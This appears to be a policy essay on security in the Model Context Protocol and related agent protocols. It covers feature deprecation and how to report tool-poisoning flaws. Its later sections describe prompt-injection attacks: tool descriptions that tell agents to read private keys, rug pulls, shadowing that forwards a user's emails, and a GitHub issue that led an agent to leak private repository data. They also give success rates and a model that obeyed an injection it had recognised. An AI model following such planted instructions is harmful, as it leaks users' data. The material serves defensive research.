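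Some summaries overstate the rule. The July release announcement and Dhamsania's table both say that clients must validate `iss`. Under the changelog, clients must check it only if it is present, and login services SHOULD send it but don't have to. If the honest service in a mix-up attack doesn't send `iss`, a fully conforming client still gives the authorization code to the attacker. Dhamsania advises developers to validate `iss` now, before validation becomes mandatory, but this helps only with services that send it.

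An MCP version number is weak evidence that a program follows these rules. The client and server negotiate the version, but logging in also involves a third party that takes no part in the negotiation. SDKs can also lag behind the specification, as the TypeScript SDK did with its audience check.

Client developers can update their software to check issuers and keep credentials separate without waiting for any server to change, but only the server can reject a token meant for something else.

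### Risks that came with the July revision

The maintainers dropped sessions mainly so that MCP servers could handle more traffic. A busy remote server runs as many copies, and under the old design either each client had to return to the same copy or the copies had to share a session store. Now any copy can answer any request. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports Akamai's view that the change removes some old risks, such as prompts that a server starts on its own, but creates others.

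| Change | Benefit | New risk | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client returns the server's state with its answer | Any copy can continue the call | The client alters the state | The server signs it |
| The model carries identifiers between calls | The model can combine them across tools | Someone reads or plants an identifier | The server checks the owner on every call |
| Headers repeat the method and tool name | Gateways needn't read the body | Header and body disagree | The server rejects the mismatch |
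| Headers can carry tool inputs | Gateways can use those values | Secrets end up in proxy logs | Developers keep secrets out of headers |
| The client can leave while a task runs | No open connection | Attackers start costly jobs and disappear | The operator sets quotas |

In the maintainers' example of the first risk, a server asks the user to confirm the deletion of three files and gives the client a block of state to send back with the answer. The state is only Base64-encoded, so the client can decode it and read the list of files. If the server trusted whatever came back, a modified client could get the user's consent for those three files and then substitute others. This matters most when the state contains something the client couldn't otherwise choose, such as another customer's file. The server can prevent the substitution by signing the state and tying it to the user and the original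 request. SDKs could do this by default, which would be safer than relying on every developer to remember.

Identifiers such as a shopping basket's number now pass through the conversation as ordinary text. The maintainers consider this an advantage because the model can reason about them. Kale objects that anyone who can read or insert text in the conversation can steal or plant an identifier, which he calls "a valid credential". An identifier is a valid credential only if the server treats possession of it as proof of authorization. A server that checks whether the basket belongs to the logged-in user will refuse a stolen number, but a server without logins cannot make that check.

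A request whose header names a harmless search but whose body contains a deletion could get past a gateway that checks only the header. The specification requires servers to reject such requests, so the danger comes from servers that don't compare the two. Requests in the old protocol could also avoid the gateway's check, because the method header was not required before July and a dual-era server may accept both old and new requests at the same address. A gateway that relies on the headers therefore has to block requests that lack them or read their bodies.

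These risks are familiar from web development and have standard remedies. Sessions weren't safe either, as the Python SDK's flaws showed. The change still seems worthwhile, though it leaves more of the work to developers.

### Which revisions are in use

Nobody appears to have published a count of deployed MCP servers by revision. Kale cites an April scan by the company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet, but gives no breakdown by version, and the scan predates the current revision. The count can't be inferred from SDK downloads, because a new SDK can support old revisions too. According to MCP's deprecation policy, the project has no shared telemetry.

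In A2A, each agent's operator can see from the header which versions its callers use, but nobody collects the figures. SDK release dates are only an indirect measure of delay, because they show how soon developers could upgrade but not how many did. Ghumare reports that A2A's JavaScript SDK reached 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification was frozen, and that the project's six SDKs "do not land together". MCP's four main SDKs, by contrast, supported the July revision on the day it appeared.

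Researchers should now find it easy to scan public MCP servers and make a rough count by protocol version. Every server on the current revision must answer `server/discover` with the versions it supports, and older servers can usually be recognised because they fail to do so. The scan could be repeated every month. It would miss local and internal servers, and it would show which versions servers accept, not which ones clients use, so operators would have to add figures from their own logs.

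The maintainers need such data to decide how long the SDKs should support old revisions. At a meeting in March 2026, large implementers described supporting them indefinitely as "corrosive tech debt". An attacker can also try to make a program use any old revision it still accepts.

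## Deprecating and removing unsafe features

A new protocol revision does not protect anyone who still accepts the old one. Someone eventually has to remove the unsafe feature, which usually breaks working programs. The people who run the web's encryption have done this several times, so their experience is a reasonable guide to how long removal takes and who makes it happen.

### How the web dropped SSL 3.0, RC4 and early TLS

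| | SSL 3.0 | RC4 | TLS 1.0 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious attack | October 2014 (POODLE) | March 2013 | September 2011 (BEAST, on TLS 1.0) |
| Formal ban by the IETF | June 2015 (RFC 7568) | February 2015 (RFC 7465) | March 2021 (RFC 8996) |
| Time from attack to ban | 8 months | 1 year 11 months | 9 years 6 months |
| Firefox and Chrome switch it off | December 2014 to January 2015 | January 2016 | Summer 2020 |
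| Share of connections before the switch-off | About 0.3% (Firefox) | 0.13% (Chrome) | 0.5% (Chrome) |

Browsers dropped SSL 3.0 quickly because hardly anyone needed it, but servers were slower. *Coming of Age* (Kotzias et al., 2018) reports that about 45% of servers in internet-wide scans still accepted SSL 3.0 in September 2015, and roughly a quarter did in May 2018. By then, the remaining server support made little difference to people with up-to-date browsers, because a connection can use an old protocol only if both ends accept it.

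RC4 is a cipher for encrypting TLS traffic. When researchers published a practical attack on it in 2013, about half of TLS traffic used it, partly because experts had recommended it as a way to avoid the BEAST attack. Two and a half years later, Google found that only 0.13% of Chrome's connections used it. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla then announced together that they would remove it.

TLS 1.0 lasted much longer because browser makers found a way to block BEAST without abandoning the protocol. The payment-card industry set the first hard deadline. In April 2015 its security council told merchants to stop using SSL and early TLS by 30 June 2016, and in December it postponed the date by two years. A merchant that missed the deadline risked failing its security assessment. In October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that their browsers would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in early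 2020. Mozilla did so in March 2020 but soon switched them back on because some government websites with Covid-19 information still depended on them. It switched them off again that summer.

The IETF banned SSL 3.0 and early TLS only after the main browsers had acted against them. Slower sites upgraded because they risked losing visitors or failing an assessment. Browser makers could also choose when to drop the protocols, because they had measured how many connections this would break.

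### MCP's policy for retiring features

Until 2026, MCP's maintainers had no rule for retiring anything. They called some features "deprecated" and others "soft-deprecated", and gave no removal date for either. Delimarsky (2026), in *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, proposed the present rules in April as SEP-2596, and the project adopted them with the July revision. Each feature of the core specification is now in one of three states:

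| State | Still in the specification? | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Yes | Implement it as written |
| Deprecated | Yes, but due to go | Not adopt it in new programs, and move existing ones off it |
| Removed | No, though older revisions still document it | Not depend on it in programs for the new revision |

A deprecation requires a SEP that gives a reason. Delimarsky listed three: another feature covers the same uses, the feature carries a risk that nobody can mitigate in place, or too few people use it to justify its upkeep. Model Context Protocol's published policy adds any other reason the Core Maintainers consider appropriate. The list therefore barely limits their power, but the addition is useful for security. It lets them deprecate a feature that careful developers can use safely but most developers don't, even though its risk can be mitigated in place.

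The proposal must also describe how to migrate, and any replacement must already be Active. The feature then stays deprecated for at least twelve months after the release of the revision that first marks it as deprecated. The Core Maintainers may then remove it while preparing a later revision, or leave it in place for years. Removal doesn't need a second SEP, although Model Context Protocol's *Deprecation policy*, in the PHP SDK's documentation, states that it does.

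Tier 1 SDKs must mark the affected functions as deprecated in their next release, using the programming language's own mechanism so that a developer's editor can flag them. They should also print a warning when a program uses the feature. According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK tiers*, the SDK Working Group can demote a Tier 1 SDK that consistently fails to alert developers to deprecations.

The Python SDK now has its own type of run-time deprecation warning, which Python shows by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*. The warning also covers the missing `issuer` setting that left some clients exposed after September's login fix. Version 3.0 will make the setting compulsory. It will also check the token's audience by default for servers that have declared their own address. The October fixes for TypeScript lacked this kind of safe default.

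#### Expedited removal

The Core Maintainers can shorten the twelve months to as little as ninety days for an active security risk. An active security risk is a vulnerability that has no in-place mitigation and that either has a published advisory or is known to be exploited by attackers.

Under the condition about mitigation, SSL 3.0 and RC4 would probably have qualified, since neither had a satisfactory fix. BEAST alone would not have qualified TLS 1.0. MCP's stdio transport would not qualify today either, because an application can control which commands it passes to the SDK.

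Unless attackers are already using the flaw, the maintainers must publish an advisory before they can shorten the period. The procedure therefore doesn't help during an embargo, when any protection has to come from patches.

### Working out the dates

A feature doesn't disappear when its period runs out. It becomes eligible for removal in the first revision released on or after that day, and Delimarsky and Soria Parra plan revisions for 30 March and 28 September 2027. For a feature that MCP deprecated on 28 July 2026, this gives:

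| | Eligible from | First planned revision without it | Days after deprecation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal removal | 28 July 2027 | 28 September 2027 | 427 |
| Expedited removal | 26 October 2026 | 30 March 2027 | 245 |

The ninety-day minimum therefore becomes eight months. Because revisions are six months apart, a one-day minimum would give the same result. The length of the minimum matters only if the maintainers issue an extra revision between the scheduled ones.

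The wait is longer for a feature that nobody has deprecated yet. Suppose that on 5 December 2026 someone publishes an advisory about an Active feature that has no safe use:

1. The revision of 30 March 2027 marks the feature as deprecated. The proposal has to be ready by mid-January, when the text freezes, or else get through as a critical security fix.
2. The ninety days end on 28 June 2027.
3. The revision of 28 September 2027 is the first that can omit the feature, 297 days after the advisory.

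The normal twelve-month period also fits the new release calendar badly. Releases will generally fall on the last Tuesday of March and September. A feature deprecated on 30 March 2027 becomes eligible for removal on 30 March 2028, but the last Tuesday of that month is 28 March, so on a strict reading the feature has to stay until September 2028. The same problem affects features deprecated in the September 2027 release. The maintainers could avoid this by counting two releases instead of twelve months.

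### What MCP has retired so far

The first feature to be removed was JSON-RPC batching, which let a program send several requests in one message. It was added in the March 2025 revision, and the maintainers removed it 84 days later, in the June revision, without deprecating it first. They had no policy for removing features at the time. Anyone who had implemented batching promptly had wasted the effort. The current rules would have kept it for at least another year, which seems too long for such a new feature. Delimarsky raises the possibility of an experimental tier with a shorter deprecation period or none, but leaves it to a later proposal.

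Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) is the official list of features due for removal. The last column below applies its rules to the planned release dates.

| Feature | What it does | Deprecated | Replacement | Could go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP+SSE transport | Connects clients to remote servers | March 2025 | Streamable HTTP | 30 March 2027 |
| Roots | Tells a server which folders to work in | July 2026 | Tool inputs or server settings | 28 September 2027 |
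| Sampling | Lets a server request text from the host's model | July 2026 | The server calls a model provider itself | 28 September 2027 |
| Logging | Sends a server's log messages to the client | July 2026 | Ordinary logging tools | 28 September 2027 |
| Dynamic Client Registration | Signs a client up with a login service automatically | July 2026 | Client identity documents | 28 September 2027 |

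A copy of Model Context Protocol's draft list from late November shows that the maintainers had not yet removed anything under the policy.

#### The HTTP+SSE transport

MCP's original way of reaching remote servers required a long-lived connection for the server's replies. Streamable HTTP replaced it in March 2025, but client developers were slow to adopt the new method. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* found that in August 2025 only 95 of 341 clients supported it.

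With no official removal date, companies set their own. Microsoft's tool for building agents, Copilot Studio, stopped supporting the old transport after August 2025, according to *Connect your agent to an existing Model Context Protocol (MCP) server*. The data company Keboola chose 1 April 2026 in its *SSE Transport Deprecation*, and Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, chose 30 June 2026 in its *HTTP+SSE Deprecation Notice*.

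The gap between these dates affected some users. On 29 August 2025, Soankamble Rakesh Kumar (2025), in *Atlassian MCP Server support for streamable HTTP transport*, described trying to connect Atlassian's server to Copilot Studio and running into Microsoft's cut-off, and asked when Atlassian would upgrade. The new policy wouldn't have prevented this, because it only requires the replacement to be in the specification, and the server at the other end may not offer it yet.

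SEP-2596 gave the old transport three more months from the day the proposal became final. The policy was in force by the July release, so that period ended no later than 28 October 2026. The official list gives only this three-month rule, so developers have to find out when the SEP became final to work out the date. The list could easily include the date instead.

#### Roots, sampling and logging

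Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* argues chiefly that the three features burden developers for little benefit, and that few clients support roots or sampling. It treats improved security as a further benefit of deprecation. Sampling lets a server send text to the host's model, which can expose the model to hostile instructions and leak private data. Roots reveal some information about the user's folders, while logging carries little risk.

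Dropping sampling probably helps less than it appears to. A server that still needs a model will call a provider directly, using its own key and at its own expense. This is an improvement in that the server can no longer reach the host's model. But under sampling, the host could show the request to the user and ask for approval, which it can't do when the server's call bypasses it.

The SEP also promised that deprecated features would keep working unchanged in the meantime. This was only partly true, because another change in the July revision stopped servers from sending requests to clients. According to the Python SDK's documentation, a server that asks for sampling in the old way on a July-revision connection gets a warning and then an error. Servers can now use sampling and roots only by including a question in their reply to a call. Servers that use the old form have to be rewritten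 now or stay on an older revision.

*The New MCP Roadmap*, by lead maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), describes the July deprecations as the first to follow the policy. Dynamic Client Registration fits that description poorly, because the policy requires a SEP and the official list cites an ordinary pull request instead. The biggest changes in the July revision skipped deprecation altogether. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the revision removed the opening handshake, sessions, the `ping` message and the ability to resume a broken stream, all without a transition period.

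This did less damage than one might think, because two programs that both still support the November 2025 revision can carry on as before.

### The end of the Agent Communication Protocol

A project can also retire a whole specification. IBM Research introduced the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025, along with BeeAI, its platform for running agents, and gave the work to the Linux Foundation. ACP let agents exchange messages over ordinary web requests. A2A followed a month later and did much the same job. In August 2025 the ACP team announced it was joining A2A and winding down its own protocol. BeeAI moved to A2A, the team published migration instructions, and IBM's Kate Blair joined A2A's steering committee.

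For users, the merger of ACP into A2A amounted to retiring ACP and recommending A2A as its replacement, because an ACP client can't communicate with an A2A agent without an adapter. It came about five months after ACP's launch, when presumably few ACP agents were in production, and retiring it early took less work than maintaining two protocols for the same purpose.

The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) specification is still on the web, and old ACP agents can still run. If someone finds a flaw in the protocol now, no active team will write a corrected version. A CNA could still assign a CVE ID, and the CVE format has a tag for products that were already unsupported when the ID was assigned. The advisory would have to recommend moving to A2A. It should also spell out the protocol's name, because two unrelated protocols have the same initials: the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code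 editors to coding agents, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which is for purchases.

A project that retires a specification could make this easier by keeping a monitored security contact and putting a notice at the top of the text that no fixes will follow.

### Three gaps in the policy

Delimarsky lists several questions that SEP-2596 leaves open, and three of them bear on security.

#### Usage data

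The policy allows maintainers to deprecate a feature that hardly anyone uses, but low usage is hard to establish without shared telemetry. The case against sampling is based on a table of which clients support it, which doesn't show how often they use it. For now, the maintainers have to rely on what the SDK teams tell them about usage.

Researchers outside the project have begun to measure part of this. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) and an earlier preprint by Sunkavalli probe servers from a public registry with requests in the old and new forms. Host makers could add figures for clients, as browser makers did with TLS.

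#### Warnings in the messages

A developer who uses no official SDK and doesn't read the changelog gets no warning before a feature disappears. Delimarsky suggests a field in the server's responses that marks a feature as deprecated, like the warning header in Kubernetes. The field would need a separate proposal, and the Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals (SEPs) lists none on the subject.

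Atlassian's experience shows why the field would be useful. Before it retired the old transport, it put a notice at the start of its tools' results, with a request to "include this notice in your response to the user". Paul Harder, a user commenting on Atlassian's announcement, objected that the wording looked exactly like hostile instructions to the model, and Harder's own coding agent had flagged it as suspicious. An agent that didn't flag the notice would have passed it on as though it came from the software's operator. If such notices became normal, people and models might become less likely to question hostile ones.

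Harder is right that Atlassian had a real problem, because it needed to reach the users of clients it didn't control and the protocol gave it no other place for the message. Harder suggests using the existing web headers `Deprecation` and `Sunset`. These would work over HTTP if clients checked them, but not for local servers that use stdio. A field in MCP's own messages would cover both cases, provided the host showed it to the user or developer and kept it away from the model.

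#### Support for old revisions

No rule specifies how long an SDK must support an old revision or when it must stop. The Model Context Protocol's versioning page allows programs to support several revisions at once and sets no end date for that support.

If an SDK supports too few revisions, developers might never see the deprecation warnings. Suppose an SDK handled only the latest revision, and a developer updated it in June 2026 and next in October 2027. The first version would predate the deprecation of sampling, and the second might come after its removal. Such a long gap is plausible because *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* cites research that found most programs using popular Java libraries stay on a single version. Delimarsky proposes that Tier 1 SDKs support every revision released in at least the past twelve months.

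That would set a minimum, but security also requires a maximum, because an SDK that supports every revision forever also keeps every removed feature. The SEP on sampling assumed that a separate proposal would give each revision one year of support, but the index of accepted and final SEPs lists no such proposal. If the maintainers adopted the one-year period, the March 2027 revision, which will still include sampling, would be supported until March 2028.

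### Ninety days against a faster attacker

Ninety days is far too slow to protect users. In October, attackers were breaking into decoy servers through the PHP flaws within five days of the fixes. But even removing a feature from the specification in five days wouldn't protect anyone, because SDK teams may keep the feature for as long as they support a revision that had it, and programs already running don't change.

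Removing a feature too quickly can also cause problems. An agent that loses a tool partway through a job may leave the work half finished, and its operator may not learn why. Companies often avoid this risk by never removing anything. *MCP Just Handed You a Deprecation Policy. Steal It* (Nwodo, 2026) describes teams that add a new version of a tool but keep the old one running, with no owner or end date. The old version returns slightly wrong results until a customer notices. Nwodo calls this the most common failure in MCP systems that have been in use for a while, based on one engineer's experience rather than a survey. Nwodo suggests that companies apply MCP's deprecation policy to their own tools, giving each a named owner, a tracked version and a published end date.

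The two costs are easier to balance if switching a feature off and removing it from the specification are separate steps. Mozilla and Google switched SSL 3.0 off within about three months of POODLE, and the IETF formally banned it later. For MCP, the SDK teams would release a new version on the same day as the advisory. It would refuse the unsafe feature by default, but a documented setting could restore it for operators who have no alternative yet. Ninety days would be a sensible time for those operators to migrate. Mozilla's reversal in March 2020 is a good reason to make switching a feature off easy to undo.

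A team that blocks a dangerous feature in its SDK might be penalised under the project's own rules. Tier 1 SDKs have to implement every feature that isn't experimental, including optional ones such as sampling, and an SDK that fails a conformance test for four weeks can lose its tier. Skipped and disputed tests don't count, so the maintainers could suspend the relevant test when they approve the block. It would be better to write this into the policy before an emergency.

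An SDK update still reaches only the developers who install it. MCP's closest equivalent to the browser makers is the few companies whose hosts most people use. If they all stopped offering an unsafe feature on the same announced date, server developers would have to follow, and no single host would lose customers by going first. Microsoft has already shown that a host can drop a feature. It stopped offering the old transport about five months after the replacement appeared, long before the specification set any date. Agent protocols have no obvious counterpart to the payment-card council, although large customers could require a minimum revision in their contracts.

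## Handling flaws that depend on how a model behaves

Maintainers can remove a transport or a login method but not tool descriptions, because a model can't choose a tool without them. The descriptions have to be in ordinary language, and a model can't reliably tell a description from an instruction. In a tool poisoning attack, an attacker plants instructions in a description, and the harm occurs when the model follows them.

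The ordinary way of handling vulnerabilities relies on several assumptions that fail here:

| Step | Usual assumption | Tool poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the flaw | Some program or text is at fault | Every message conforms to the protocol |
| Reproducing it | The same input gives the same result | The result varies by model and by run |
| Fixing it | A patch closes the flaw | A patch makes success less likely |
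| Checking the fix | The version number shows who is safe | A provider can update a model under the same name |

*MCPSecBench* (2025) tried 17 kinds of attack on three platforms. The attacks on the protocol itself, such as intercepting messages in transit, worked on all three every time. With flaws this consistent, unlike those that depend on how a model behaves, a maintainer can test once, fix the flaw and test again.

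### The Invariant Labs disclosures

Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, made tool poisoning widely known on 1 April 2025 with its *MCP Security Notification*. The notification describes a tool that supposedly added two numbers, but whose description also contained instructions for the model to read the user's private keys and pass them to the tool as an extra input. The coding agent Cursor followed these instructions. It asked the user to approve the call in a dialogue box that hid most of what it was about to send.

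The same post covers two variations. In a "rug pull", a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. In "shadowing", a malicious server's description changes how the agent uses another server's tool. Invariant used shadowing to make Cursor send all of a user's emails to the attacker through a legitimate email server. Invariant also created the WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA describes, according to *mcp-security-workshop* (2026), a catalogue of MCP exploits.

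Invariant's post names Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and Cursor as susceptible and doesn't mention telling any of them beforehand. If Invariant didn't tell them, that is easier to defend than it would be for an ordinary bug, because nobody could have prepared a complete patch during an embargo, and users could protect themselves at once by disconnecting servers they didn't trust. But the flaw in Cursor's dialogue box was an ordinary interface fault that its makers could have repaired in a few weeks. A private report about the dialogue box, followed by a public warning about the whole class of attack, would have served users better.

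Invariant asked clients to show users the full descriptions, to keep servers from influencing each other's tools, and to pin descriptions. A client pins a description by storing a hash (a short fingerprint of the text) when the user approves the tool, and raising an alarm if the text later changes. Some add-on tools now do this, but the protocol doesn't. The Model Context Protocol project closed a proposal for signed tool definitions without merging it in July 2025. Its Security Interest Group still lists as an open topic whether a change after approval is a new version, a reason to ask the user again, or a security event.

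That seems slow, because rug pulls are the one part of the problem with a conventional fix. Pinning compares two hashes, which requires no judgement about what the text means and gives the same answer every time. The catalogue also reports a real case involving the npm package postmark-mcp. Pinning would lead to more prompts, since honest developers change their descriptions too, and it wouldn't catch hostile text in a tool's results.

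#### The GitHub server

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes an attack that needs no malicious server. Anyone can post an issue (a bug report or request) on a public GitHub repository. Invariant posted one containing instructions to the model, then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the instructions, fetched information from the same account's private repositories and published it in the public one, including the demonstration user's salary and plan to move to South America.

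The user could have reduced the risk by giving the agent access to fewer repositories, and the host could have reduced it by limiting each session to one. Claude Desktop asks before each tool call by default, but Invariant notes that many users choose "Always Allow". DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* observes that everything in the attack worked as designed. Invariant said GitHub alone couldn't solve the problem by patching its server.

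GitHub did change the server, though. On 13 August, 79 days after the disclosure, GitHub (2025) announced that the remote server would block a tool call to a public repository if the call contained an exposed secret, but most users can override the block. On 10 December, GitHub (2025) added two more defences: the server now removes invisible text from issues and pull requests by default, and an optional "lockdown mode" withholds public content written by people who can't push code to the repository.

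Of these changes, only lockdown mode seems aimed at an attack like Invariant's. A salary doesn't look like a password, so a scan for secrets would probably have missed it, and the attacker's instructions don't have to be hidden. But lockdown mode also hides bug reports written by strangers, which are a major reason to have public issues. DevClass raised this objection in May, when someone had already proposed such a filter. So Invariant was right that no server patch would remove the flaw, but GitHub could still do a good deal about it.

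The December announcement starts with a way to load fewer tools and doesn't mention Invariant. An operator looking for a security notice could easily have missed it.

### How often the attack works

Three studies have measured tool poisoning across several models. *MCPTox* (2025) used tools from 45 real servers, and *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) tested four OpenAI models. The most recent, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), is by Shaikh and Montaruli, two researchers at the monitoring company Dynatrace.

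| Study | What counted as success | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPTox | The model produced the harmful tool call | 36.5% | Up to 72.8% |
| MCP Pitfall Lab | An automatic check confirmed the attack | 22.6% | 18.3% to 25.1% |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | The agent made the attacker's call, or the attacker's address received a request | 22.9% | 0.4% to 49.7% |

Shaikh and Montaruli connected each agent to an honest server and a malicious one, and planted a secret in its files. They ran 45 attacks on 18 models through 12 setups, which were 11 frameworks (libraries for building agents) and OpenAI's interface without a framework. That made 9,720 tests, of which 9,215 gave a usable result.

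The choice of model made by far the biggest difference. Claude Fable 5 failed in 0.4% of tests, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5%, GPT-5.5 in 12.4% and Amazon Nova Pro in 49.7%. Nine of the 12 setups were within three percentage points of each other, and none of the frameworks checked descriptions for hostile instructions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, only because it does not allow two tools to have the same name, which happened to block 14 of the 45 attacks.

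Newer or more capable models aren't always safer. MCPTox found some of its highest attack success rates among more capable models. In the Dynatrace tests, Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as Mistral Large 2.

The success rate also depends heavily on how success is defined, and someone could honestly report either 2.8% or 22.9% from the same experiment. The researchers confirmed that the secret reached the attacker's address in 255 tests, or 2.8% of the usable ones. The lower figure understates the danger, because in many other tests the agent handed the data to a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and sent nothing further.

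Results for one model can differ just as much between studies. GPT-4o-mini failed in 61.8% of MCPTox's tests and 25.0% of MCP Pitfall Lab's.

Shaikh and Montaruli ran the whole experiment twice. The overall rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points, but the verdict changed on 635 individual tests. A vendor therefore learns rather little from seeing an attack fail once.

A model's own account of an attack doesn't reliably show whether the attack succeeded. In four of the ten tests that Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the text as a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway.

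These rates may understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. The researchers used published techniques and gave every model the same attacks, so some models may have been trained on similar text. Success also depended on how the instructions were written. Instructions in Chinese or German presented as a compliance requirement worked 66% of the time, while instructions hidden in invisible characters never worked. The tests date from late July 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

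### What the CVE rules allow

Under rule 4.2.3 of the CVE Program, a CNA must not decide whether to assign an ID solely on the type of technology, and the rule gives AI as an example. A CNA therefore can't refuse an ID just because the flaw is in a model. A better argument for keeping models out of the CVE list, made by NVIDIA, is that most attacks on them exploit expected behaviour. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for models deliberately backdoored in training.

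The lack of a complete fix isn't a reason to refuse an ID either, because CNAs are to assign them whether or not a fix exists (rule 4.2.7).

The biggest obstacle is Rule 4.1.6, under which the ability to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique shouldn't normally count as a vulnerability. A model's refusals seem to fit that description well, and without such a rule every new wording that fooled a model could qualify for its own ID. The rule makes exceptions for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific flaws in how someone implemented a technique.

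GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) reports a flaw in the implementation of GitHub's lockdown mode. When several people shared one server, the server made its lockdown checks with the first user's credentials. This was an ordinary bug, and version 1.1.2 fixed it.

Whether a defence is "fundamentally ineffective" is harder to judge, because the rules give no threshold. Nova Pro failed in half the tests, so a CNA could reasonably say that its refusals aren't a defence. But I would not make the ID depend on a percentage that changes with the next model update.

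If an application relies only on a model's refusals to prevent a stranger's text from being used to access a user's private files, the application is missing a control, and the CNA can assign a CVE ID for the missing control.

The CVE Program's AI Working Group leans toward the same view. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group drafted a playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should get IDs, and stressed that most issues arise in applications, not in the models themselves. The CWE catalogue already has an entry for prompt injection. According to guidance reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, that entry is suitable for describing a vulnerability's root cause, but a different one may fit better if the prompt drew on third-party sources that shouldn't have been trusted.

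| Case | Rule | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A new wording gets past a model's refusals | 4.1.6 | No ID |
| A defence has a coding error | 4.1.6, exception | An ID for the product with the defence |
| Someone publishes a server built to poison agents | 4.1.7, on deliberately malicious code | No ID |
| Someone turns an honest package malicious | 4.1.8, on modified products | Possibly an ID |
| An approval box hides what the agent will send | The definition of a vulnerability | Arguably an ID for the host |
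| A host ignores a changed description | 4.1.13 | Probably none yet |

The last of these outcomes could change, because rule 4.1.13 allows for changing attitudes. If most hosts began pinning descriptions, users would come to expect it, and a host that didn't would look defective. Under rule 4.4.4, the programme must also consider updating its rules if a consensus develops around a "vulnerability-like" issue.

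### Reports that state a success rate

A maintainer needs more detail than "the agent leaked my files" to act on a flaw report. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors for a standard AI Flaw Report. Each report would identify the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For a flaw in a model's output, it would also include how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts.

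The measurements of tool poisoning suggest what such a report needs:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model, version and date | Eight of the 18 model names in the Dynatrace tests had no dated version, so a later test could reach a different model |
| Host or framework, with version | Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 points across nine similar setups |
| The user's prompt and the connected tools | GPT-4o failed in 36.1% of MCP Pitfall Lab's singular prompts but 14.0% of its compound ones |
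| What counts as success | The Dynatrace results give 2.8% or 22.9% |
| Successes and total runs | Individual verdicts change between runs |

The number of times a maintainer tries an attack affects whether they believe the report. If an attack works 5% of the time and a maintainer tries it ten times, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the maintainer will probably close a valid report as impossible to reproduce. A 95% chance of at least one success requires 59 attempts.

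Repeated runs cost money and may breach the model provider's terms of service, which can forbid automated data collection. Longpre and Appel therefore want providers to promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules. They say their format builds on work by the AI Incident Database, the AI Vulnerability Database and MITRE, among others. Shaikh and Montaruli have published their test program, mcpvenom, so a maintainer can rerun their attacks.

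A vendor could use the same figures to define a fix, stating the rate before and after the change. The tests would include attacks that its engineers hadn't seen while making the change, because the improvement might otherwise apply only to the wording in the vulnerability report.

### Telling the model's developer

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. MCP's SDK maintainers said protection against rug pulls comes from "host-side review of tool calls". The maintainers of LangChain, a framework, said their library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". They also rejected a report about skipped input checks, a flaw that depends less on how a model behaves. Microsoft, which makes the AutoGen framework, said the attacker must already control the server and that AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset,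 which makes Haystack, took a similar view but promised to clarify its documentation.

Some of these answers are reasonable. A library that carries messages can't easily judge what they mean, and the argument about trusted servers is strong for a local server, which can already read the user's files without manipulating a model. The argument is weaker for a remote server. A remote weather service has no access to the user's email, but tool poisoning may give it some, which users didn't agree to when they trusted it to report the weather.

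None of the five reports went to a company in its role as a model developer. This is odd, because the study credits the models with nearly all the resistance it found. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 failed in 12.5% and 14.5% of tests, while its newer models failed in less than 2%. No change to a framework in the study made nearly as large a difference.

Another reason to tell model developers, according to Longpre and Appel, is that a flaw in one model often exists in similar ones. Researchers who find such a flaw may report it to only one company, or not at all. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to every affected party and set the publication date.

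In April 2025, CERT/CC published a note on two jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, which worked on chatbots from several companies. Some of the companies changed their services. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), from CERT/CC's parent body, the Software Engineering Institute, discusses what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE IDs.

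It makes sense to send model developers the test cases and success rates at the same time as the host's makers get their report, although more recipients make a leak more likely, as with any embargo. A model developer can't promise that training will remove the behaviour, or update copies of an open model that other people run. The host can restrict what the agent does while the developer works on the model.

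### Scores that count permissions and autonomy

The standard severity score barely reflects what an agent could do once someone has misled it. In the GitHub attack, an agent that can read only one public repository could leak almost nothing, while one that runs with "Always Allow" and has access to a company's private code could leak all of it.

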